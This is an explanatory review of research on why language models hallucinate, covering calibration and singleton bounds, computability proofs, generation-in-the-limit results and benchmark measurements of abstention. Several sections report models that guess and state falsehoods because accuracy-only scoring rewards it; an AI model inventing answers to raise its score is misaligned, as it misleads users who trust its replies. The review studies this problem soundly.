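A well-calibrated model would get at least about 19% of birthday questions wrong. A model that got none wrong would have a calibration error (δ) of at least 0.189.

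The bound can hardly be improved, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated method whose error rate in this example is at most about 20%. It memorises every date it has seen and guesses the others at random. It also abstains on each question exactly as often as people do. If half the replies to a question are "I don't know", it abstains half the time and invents a date the other half. This explains why adding examples of people admitting ignorance does not stop a base model from inventing answers. The model learns to abstain as often as people do, rather than when it lacks the answer.

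The guarantee weakens for smaller datasets, falling to about 8% with a million examples and disappearing with 100,000. The drop comes from the allowance for bad luck and does not mean that models trained on less data make fewer errors.

### What the singleton rate explains

National capitals appear often in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model must get any of them wrong, and models rarely do. The same is true of Einstein's birthday, but not of the birthday of someone known only from one obituary. The 19% is an average that assumes users ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training data. A service should do better than this if its users ask mainly about celebrities, and worse if they are tracing obscure ancestors.

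Some facts can appear only once even in a copy of much of the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicates, and that the minutes of a local meeting may contain details that nobody repeats. In many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears once however large the collection grows. More data would then cover more facts but also add new ones that appear only once.

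A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. Most publications are mentioned in several places, such as authors' web pages and library indexes, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often made up book and article references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit between the model and the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same documents. They explain errors in counting letters similarly. DeepSeek-R1 spells out "DEEPSEEK" before answering and reliably finds one D, while DeepSeek-V3, probably trained on similar data, does not.

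Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data. They found that it broadly holds, but the exact coefficients vary considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The birthday calculation is therefore better evidence of a cause of hallucination than of how often a commercial chatbot will be wrong. The proof also assumes flawless training data, whereas real data contains errors that a model can also repeat.

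### New statements and the limits of more data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid the errors it leads to. They use Kalai and Vempala's original framework, which has no questions or abstentions, and define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data.

They assume that at most *K* statements are true, and that all *U* unseen statements are equally likely to be among them. Each unseen statement then has at most a *K*/*U* chance of being true. If a million statements are true and a trillion are unseen, that chance is at most one in a million, so with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false.

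A model cannot reliably avoid falsehoods by changing how it distributes its guesses among unseen statements. Nearly all of its guesses will be false if it spreads them widely, and it has no way to choose the true statements if it concentrates on a few. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination altogether only by never saying anything new. A calibrated model cannot do that if some true statements are missing from its data, because it has to give them some probability.

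One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds contained a correction that grew with the number of training documents, so for a large enough collection the bound no longer guaranteed any errors. They could remove the correction only by adding an assumption about how often unseen facts would occur. Das and Srivastava avoid the correction without that assumption. More data may still help, since a larger collection may leave fewer facts unseen and may reduce innovation, but most of the new statements the model still makes will be false.

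Their bound linking missing facts to the amount of innovation is much weaker than the singleton bound because it divides the missing probability by *K* + 1. If the unseen facts have a total probability of 20% and there are a million true statements, the guaranteed rate of innovation is at most 0.00002%. The result is strong about what happens once a model innovates, but it provides only a weak lower bound on how much the model will innovate.

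Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. Each model predicted the next word from the previous one to six words. A human and four AI models judged whether the outputs could be reviews, and the share they rejected closely followed the share that was new. This is weak evidence about factual error, because the judges would have accepted a fluent review of a meal that nobody ate.

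### When a model can infer new truths

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is plausible for lunches and birthdays, but it fails for facts that follow rules. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 572 < 120523. This inequality may not appear in the training data, but a model that has learned how numbers work can identify it as true. They therefore restrict their theorem to arbitrary facts, and say there is no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic ones. A person's lunches can also be systematic, if they eat the same thing in the same place every day.

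Both pairs of researchers allow some unseen statements to be up to *r* times as likely as the average, which changes *K*/*U* to *rK*/*U* in Das and Srivastava's result. But in the example with a million truths and a trillion unseen statements, a single new statement that the data make practically certain would require an *r* of at least a million, and the guarantee would vanish. The theorem is therefore informative only about a body of facts that excludes everything a model could infer.

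The is-it-valid theorem of 2025 does not require answers to be random and independent. If a model has learned a rule, such as correct spelling, it can separate valid texts from errors, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is low and the guaranteed error rate falls with it. Only the singleton bound requires random and independent answers, and it would fail for someone whose twin's birthday is well known.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model could find a new truth only by extraordinary luck. This equal-likelihood assumption is hard to reconcile with the open problems that AI systems have solved. They therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If every candidate on the frontier has between a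 10% and a 50% chance of being true, the model can expect to produce between one and nine falsehoods for each discovery.

The researchers tested the idea by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from none to all. They then tested the models on materials added to a database after the training data was collected, and counted a discovery only when a model gave the exact formula. The models made more discoveries when a larger share of the training examples had combinations that appeared only once. The same happened when the models proposed edits to DNA sequences. The effect persisted when the researchers held the number of different combinations fixed, so the variety of the training data did not explain it.

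The researchers measured falsehoods in one of the materials tests, using gpt-oss-20b and unseen materials from the same period as the training data. Discoveries and hallucinations rose together, as the theory predicts. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration worsened as the share of once-seen combinations rose, and additional once-seen combinations no longer led to more discoveries. The exact-match rule is strict, since a different material with the required properties would not have counted as a discovery.

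These results make facts that appear only once in the training data look less like a defect. A model that never went beyond its training data would avoid one source of falsehood but discover nothing. However, this tradeoff applies to what a model proposes before anyone checks it, and Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

### Systems that decline to answer

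The preprint by Kalai and colleagues contains a simple counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. The system combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It answers if the question is in the database or is a well-formed calculation, and otherwise replies "I don't know". If the database is correct, the system never states a falsehood. It can also produce new statements, because the calculator will give correct sums that nobody has written down. This does not conflict with Das and Srivastava's theorem, because sums follow rules, which violates the theorem's assumption.

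The counterexample is also consistent with the is-it-valid theorem, because the system abstains on many questions that people answer in real text, which makes its δ large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that only base models must hallucinate, and in *Nature* they add that a model after good post-training should be poorly calibrated. Calibration here means matching the frequencies of real text, so poor calibration is not necessarily a fault. A model could assign each guess the exact probability that it was right and still have a large δ, because it withheld the unlikely guesses.

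The lookup system cannot summarise a report or write a letter, and it abstains on everything its builders did not foresee. A general-purpose model would have to recognise when it lacked an answer. There is some reason to think it could, since Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's own probabilities, its internal activity or its answers to further questions. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in a talk in December 2025 that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. One obstacle is that most tests give no credit for abstaining. Whether a model can avoid hallucinating also depends on how hallucination is defined. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count "I don't know" as a hallucination, and by that standard the lookup system hallucinates constantly.

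According to Kalai and colleagues, false statements are inherent in models that reproduce the frequencies of real text when the facts follow no pattern and many of them appear only once in the training data. They are not inherent in using neural networks or predicting one word at a time. The proofs do not show that a model must err on facts that recur often or follow from a rule it could learn, although a poor model may still get them wrong. They also do not cover mistakes caused by missing details in the question, such as whether a user who asked about phones meant landlines.

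## Proofs that cover every computable model, and what they leave open

The birthday proofs apply to models that reproduce the frequencies of real text. Xu and colleagues wanted to prove a limit for every language model that a computer could run, whatever its design or training. Their proof relies on the diagonal argument rather than statistics. Georg Cantor devised this argument in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

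### The diagonal argument

A model is a program, which is a finite string of symbols, so we can number the models. We can number the questions too. The table shows three imaginary models' answers to three numerical questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 6 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answers, first version | 5 | 3 | 4 |
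| Correct answers, second version | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The first version adds one to each number on the diagonal (4, 2, 3). Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. If the table goes on forever, every model in it is wrong at least once.

One error per model would hardly matter, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the result. In the second version, the correct answer to question n is one more than the largest answer that models 1 to n gave to it. Model 1 is therefore wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong on every question from the second onwards, and so on, so every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. More training does not help, because each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model in the list.

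If a program can list the models, another program can compute these correct answers. All current models can be listed because they finish within a certain kind of time limit. No program can list exactly the programs that always give an answer, so for this wider class Xu and colleagues construct separate correct answers for each model.

Nothing in the argument refers to learning. A row of the table could equally represent a pocket calculator or a medical program with hand-written rules, so the proof gives no reason to think that statistical models make more errors than other programs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* nevertheless presents the result as a limit on learning systems, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites it as part of a "theoretical ceiling" on models that generate text piece by piece.

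The correct answers are also artificial, since we chose them after seeing what the models would say. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more natural example, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. So a model that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could store the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest, which would give us the program Turing proved impossible. Programmers do ask chatbots whether their code will hang, but a careful system can reply that it cannot tell.

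### Infinitely many failures can be rare

Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem and strengthen it in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Their version has a single set of correct answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often, and it allows a question to have several acceptable answers. But they argue that the probability of a failure matters in practice, rather than the number of possible failures.

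Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first twenty questions and wrong on all the rest has infinitely many failures. But those failures have a total probability of (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, so users see an error about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that suitable training can make the probability of error as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. Their method, the Rote Memorizer, stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. Given enough examples, the stored questions will include nearly every question users are likely to ask. The proof assumes that the training data contains acceptable answers and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions.

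The amount of data required is impractically large. An alphabet of 27 symbols allows about 200 trillion strings of ten characters. Even if 99.5% of questions were no longer than that, the proof's formula would require more than 10<sup>19</sup> examples to guarantee, with 98% confidence, an error rate below 2%. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about language. They do not suggest that anyone use the memoriser. They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

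That conclusion seems right, but it gives little reason to expect low error rates in practice. The memoriser gets arbitrary facts right only because it has seen them all, which would also bring the singleton rate to zero.

### When new cases keep arriving

The reply's weakest assumption is that future questions will resemble past ones. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that more data can largely remove hallucination in a "closed world", where this holds. (Xu did not work on the diagonal proof, and he criticises it for counting every kind of error, and even "I don't know", as a hallucination.) In an open world, new situations and tasks keep arriving, and what a system has learned may not apply to them. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and grows more confident with each feeding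 that it always will be, until the day it is slaughtered.

Bowen Xu distinguishes false memorisation, in which a model contradicts something in its training data, from false generalisation, in which it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. Developers can in principle correct every false memorisation, since the training data are finite, but Xu considers false generalisation inevitable.

Suppose that 3% of this year's questions are of a kind that did not exist when the training data ended. Suzuki and colleagues' theorem then cannot guarantee an error rate below 3%, however much older data the developers add. But the lack of a guarantee does not make errors inevitable. A turkey that expects to be fed every day is always right if the farmer feeds it every day for as long as it lives. The open-world argument is the philosophical problem of induction, which applies to people as much as to models,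 and it gives no estimate of how often either will be wrong.

Bowen Xu also argues that abstention does not solve the problem. A system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2 without being told the answer. Xu adds that a second model trained to detect errors would not solve the problem either, because it would also meet cases unlike its training data. These are good objections to a system that abstains on everything new, but they are weaker against one that abstains only when it has little relevant information.

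### Generating valid statements without knowing the rules

A system that can choose what to say has an easier task than one that must answer someone else's question, as in the diagonal argument. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this easier task as a game. They define a "language" as any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner must produce a string from the chosen language that the adversary has not yet revealed. The learner is never told whether its string was correct. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is correct.

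Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some learner can succeed for every countable list of candidates, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that, even for quite simple lists, no learner can always work out which language the adversary picked.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how both results can hold. Suppose the strings are whole numbers and the adversary picks either all of them or all those from some starting point upwards. The learner has seen every number from −5 to 100. It cannot tell whether the starting point is −5 or a lower number, or whether there is one at all, but it can say 101, which is valid in every case.

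A learner can eventually stop producing falsehoods, even against an adversary and with no assumptions about probability. This holds even if the adversary supplies a prompt that the learner has to complete. However, the learner needs a list of candidates that includes the right one, and a way to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. It also can't know when it has made its last mistake, unless the list is finite.

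### The cost in breadth

A learner that outputs 101, 102 and 103 is always right, but it will never output −6, even if every whole number is valid. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most of the interesting lists of candidates, no learner can avoid both mode collapse and hallucination at once.

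The whole-number example shows why. A learner that is willing to say −6 will be wrong if the numbers start at −5. Suppose instead that the learner keeps to the range it has seen. Once it settles on the numbers from −5 upwards, the adversary reveals −6. Once it settles on −6 upwards, the adversary reveals −7, and so on. In the end the adversary has revealed every whole number, so all of them were valid, and the learner kept leaving some out.

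Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to examples drawn at random, so it does not depend on an adversary. The result covers every system that produces text one token at a time, including a language model that can run code. For systems whose range of outputs eventually stops changing, it holds even if they are allowed to leave out a finite number of valid strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) also proved, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, that the tradeoff is inherent in this game.

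The loss may be smaller than this suggests. Kleinberg and Wei had earlier proved that a learner can eventually produce only valid strings and still cover half of the language, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings. No learner can guarantee more than half, even if it knows the language, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. This is consistent with the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, which concerns the strings a learner could produce at one moment, whereas the half includes every string it ever produces. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) shows that good overall coverage can still leave large gaps. For some lists, there are arbitrarily long stretches of valid strings from which the learner produces almost nothing. A model with such gaps might write well on most topics and neglect one almost entirely.

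The tradeoff also depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that also sees invalid strings can achieve full breadth without hallucination for any countable list. In the whole-number example, learning that −6 is invalid would resolve the uncertainty. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide this kind of information. Raters would then have to recognise false statements, which is harder for obscure facts than for numbers.

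### How much hallucination a language requires

In the original game, a learner may make only finitely many mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) relaxes this rule and limits only the long-run share of steps on which the learner is wrong. A learner that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes infinitely many mistakes, but only 20 in its first million steps, and its long-run error rate is zero.

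They prove that the permitted error rate matters. For every rate above zero, such as 10%, there is a collection of languages that some learner can handle with that error rate but no learner can handle with a lower one. For another collection, every learner must make infinitely many errors, though their rate can be zero. For yet another, the adversary can prevent any given learner from ever producing a valid string.

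Allowing more hallucination does not always bring more breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection of languages that a learner can handle with finitely many mistakes, but only by covering a vanishing share of the language. Allowing a higher error rate does not improve that coverage. They also found that a learner can lower its error rate by repeating valid strings, but the hierarchy of rates remained when they prohibited repetition.

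All these collections are uncountable, meaning that they contain too many languages to list, even in an infinite list. Computer programs can define only countably many languages, because there are only countably many programs. The hierarchy therefore applies to extreme uncertainty about what the truth might be, and it does not give a minimum error rate for chatbots.

### The claim that engineering cannot help

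*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) makes the much broader claim that every stage of a language model's work carries some probability of hallucination. It also argues that no improvement in architecture, data or fact-checking can remove that probability, but the paper's proofs do not establish either claim.

In one proof by Banerjee and colleagues, the model states that some facts are missing from its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, the training data cannot verify it, and they count that as a hallucination too. By this standard, a model hallucinates when it correctly adds two numbers whose sum does not appear in its data. They are right that no dataset contains every fact, but a model does not have to make statements about the facts it lacks.

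Another proof starts from the halting problem. No program can predict whether every other program will stop, so, according to the proof, a model cannot predict what it will generate and might generate anything, including falsehoods. But Turing's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. We may still be able to predict what a particular program will do, and developers can make any chatbot stop by limiting the length of its replies. An unpredictable output also doesn't have to be false, and a system can check a draft before showing it to the user.

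In their argument against fact-checking, they compare a model's reply with an ideal model's and count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They treat any count above zero as a hallucination, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" cannot both be correct. As an illustration, they asked chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a sentence preceded by an endless series of countdown messages. All three failed, as any person would. Bowen Xu responds that in such cases a model can say the task is impossible.

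### Systems that consult an outside source

Xu and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to a system that gets information about the correct answers from a source other than its training examples, such as a database. Wang and colleagues formalize this exception by representing the outside source as an oracle, an imaginary device that returns an answer whenever a program queries it. They prove that there is a set of correct answers on which every ordinary model sometimes hallucinates, while a model with the oracle never does.

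The proof defines the correct answer as whatever the oracle returns, so the model only has to copy it. This shows that a perfect source makes perfect answers possible, but real databases and search engines are not perfect. The oracle also prevents errors only on the questions it covers. We could still make a new table of all the models that can consult it and choose the correct answers so that each model fails.

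The experiment in the 2025 preprint illustrates the gap between an oracle and a database. The researchers invented scientific facts, such as that an element called Aurorium superconducts at room temperature, and stored them in a database that the model Mistral-7B could search. Over 1,000 queries, the system was right about 98.6% of the time with clean data. With 15% noise, it scored 76.5%. A version that also trained the model on frequently requested facts scored about 96.5% with clean data and 92.3% with noise. Looking things up helped a great deal but did not eliminate errors, even with a clean database.

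### Truth, inputs and "I don't know"

Many of the apparent contradictions between these results disappear once we compare their assumptions.

| Result | What counts as true | Which inputs | Whether the system may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: every model fails | One correct answer per question, which can be any computable function | Infinitely many, all equally important | Abstaining counts as a mismatch |
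| Suzuki and colleagues: failures can be rare | Any set of acceptable answers | Drawn from the same distribution as the training data | Only where "I don't know" is an acceptable answer |
| Bowen Xu: errors return | Facts about a changing world | New kinds keep arriving | Yes, but not on everything new |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan: errors can stop | Membership of one language from a countable list | Valid examples only | No, but it may choose safe statements |
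| Kalavasis and colleagues: breadth brings errors | The same | Random valid examples | No, and it must cover everything valid |
| Panigrahi and colleagues: some languages require errors | Membership of one language from an uncountable collection | Valid examples only | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues: errors are permanent | Verifiable from the training data, or identical to an ideal reply | Any prompt | They do not consider it |
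| Wang and colleagues: an oracle prevents errors | Whatever the oracle returns | Any question | Refusal counts as failure |

Xu and colleagues are less strict about abstention in their discussion than in their definition. In the discussion, they allow a useful model to decline any number of questions. But once it answers a question outside its training data, they can define the correct answer to be different from the model's.

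Other work in computability theory gives abstention a larger role. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a theorem that Bastounis and colleagues proved in 2024 about systems that give equivalent answers to different wordings of a question. If such a system always answers, it will hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic. It can avoid this by saying "I don't know" on the right questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes a tradeoff between avoiding errors by abstaining and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions.

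The halting problem illustrates this tradeoff. A checker could run a program for an hour, report that it stops if it does, and otherwise abstain. It would never be wrong, but it would abstain on every program that runs forever and on every program that takes more than an hour to stop. Its developers could extend it to detect more and more kinds of endless loop, and each addition would reduce abstentions without introducing errors. They could never eliminate every abstention this way, because a checker that was always right and never abstained would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

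## Measurements of how often models guess instead of admitting ignorance

A program that checks for endless loops can wait for proof before it answers, but a chatbot rarely has proof, so it needs some threshold for how confident to be before answering. Post-training shapes that threshold, and developers judge post-training largely by test scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

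### Why guessing pays

Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point and anything else, including abstaining, earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average. Over 3,650 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guesses will gain about ten points and state about 3,640 falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about the possible answers.

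With a penalty for errors, guessing can score worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To set this threshold at *t*, a tester deducts *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) points per error. A tester who wants answers only when the model is more than 75% sure should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Kalai and colleagues used four penalties.

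| Penalty for an error | Answer only if confidence is above | Average score for answering when 80% sure | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | −3.0 |

Awarding *t* points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive. The right threshold depends on how the model is used, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include the penalty for an error in the question. A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless, as students do in exams with negative marking.

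### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten tests from four well-known leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, gave credit for "I don't know". Nine gave essentially none. In the tenth, WildBench, AI models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by inventing an answer than by admitting ignorance. The survey is small and covers only prominent tests. One of the organisations behind these leaderboards also runs a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but leaves it off its main leaderboard.

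Tests of two OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without any scoring rule and then with an instruction to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
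| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher in the first comparison, although it is wrong nearly four times as often. The second comparison reverses the ranking and suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered another 62% or so of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points to its correct answers and 55.9 to its wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when no rule was stated.

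### What happens when the penalty is stated

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether a developer who looked only at the scores would adopt a safeguard against hallucination. They tested four leading models of 2025, again on SimpleQA. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the model abstains. This check would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but it would miss a mistake that a model makes consistently.

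The table gives the results before and after the safeguard. The share of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Average score, one-point penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
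| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of three models' errors and a third of Claude's. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score.

The safeguard also performed best when the stated penalty was zero, but the researchers had to change it for that case. Abstaining cannot help when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. That result shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy a little, but it does not measure the value of abstaining.

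The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it does not show how much of today's hallucination they have caused, which would require knowing how developers chose between versions of their models. Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model that responds well to stated penalties may still guess or abstain at the wrong times when users state none.

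### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has run a test that deducts a point for each error. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models have no web access or other tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

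Another AI model sorts each response into one of four groups. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The denominator leaves out correct answers. A rate of 59% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise abstained or came close. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers are false.

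That was the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with other leading models from autumn 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
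| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The newest figure, for Carbon at medium effort, comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test. It is the lowest rate of any model on that page. The difference between Carbon's two rates suggests that a model may guess more when it reasons for longer, though two figures are weak evidence.

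One model can know more than another and still have a much higher rate. Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions, and none of their answers are partially correct.

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |
| Model C | 20 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 44% |

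The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Model A's rate is six times model B's, but their answers are equally likely to be wrong, and A answers twice as many questions. Model C's rate is a third of A's, but its answers are much more likely to be wrong than A's. The last column is therefore the one to use when deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

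Claude Fable 5.2 resembles model A. At maximum effort it had the highest accuracy on the current test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its responses were wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. The best model on the test overall therefore guesses more often than not when it lacks an answer.

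### What training can change

All these models were first trained to predict text, and according to the proofs about birthdays, this is the stage at which a model starts to invent facts. Yet their rates of guessing now range from 4% to 59%, so something after pretraining must be able to suppress most of it.

Hallucination rates can also fall sharply between successive models from the same company. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51%. Accuracy rose by four points, so OpenAI had not achieved the improvement by making the model refuse questions it could answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher, at 59%, but Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the increase does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have got worse. Google's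 rate had already fallen by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments. A new model may differ from the old one in data, size and post-training at once, and the companies do not publish enough detail to separate these factors. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Jackson and colleagues found that among models whose size is public, larger ones knew more but did not consistently guess less. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are better evidence, since only the instruction changed. Its abstention rate fell from 63% to under 2%, so how much a model knows does not determine how often it guesses.

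Training a model to abstain does not give it the facts it lacks. Even Fable 5.2 failed to correctly answer about a fifth of the questions. But the measurements lend some support to Kalai and colleagues' view that a model can lack knowledge without hallucinating. They show that developers can make guessing rare on a test of this kind, though no leading model has yet combined the lowest rate of guessing with the most knowledge.

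A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer, and one that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, and only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 scored higher. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' older question set, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues explain why abstaining may be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to determine whether it has learned enough to answer.

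The hallucination rate does not measure the harder skill of abstaining on the right questions. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate could reflect good judgment about what it knows, or a high threshold for answering that also suppresses many correct answers. Rerunning the test with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would help distinguish these explanations. GPT-5-mini's caution had lowered its accuracy by about six points.

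### How far to trust the numbers

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the original AA-Omniscience questions, working from published sources. Jackson and colleagues warn that GPT-5's wording may suit OpenAI's own models, but that does little to explain the current ranking, in which an OpenAI model has one of the higher rates. The selection of questions matters more. The developers kept questions that leading models found difficult, so the results describe how models behave near the limits of their knowledge. Someone asking about capital cities will see far fewer errors. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States and Britain.

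The grading also treats some hedged answers oddly. A model asked who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy might reply that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The answer is Ginet, and the rules count this reply as not attempted. That seems fair to a model that hedges, but it gives no credit for a useful hint. The test also covers only short answers, so it does not measure how many false details a model would include in a two-page summary.

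There is little sign that developers trained their models on the 10% of questions that Jackson and colleagues published. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, 86 models had almost the same net scores on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

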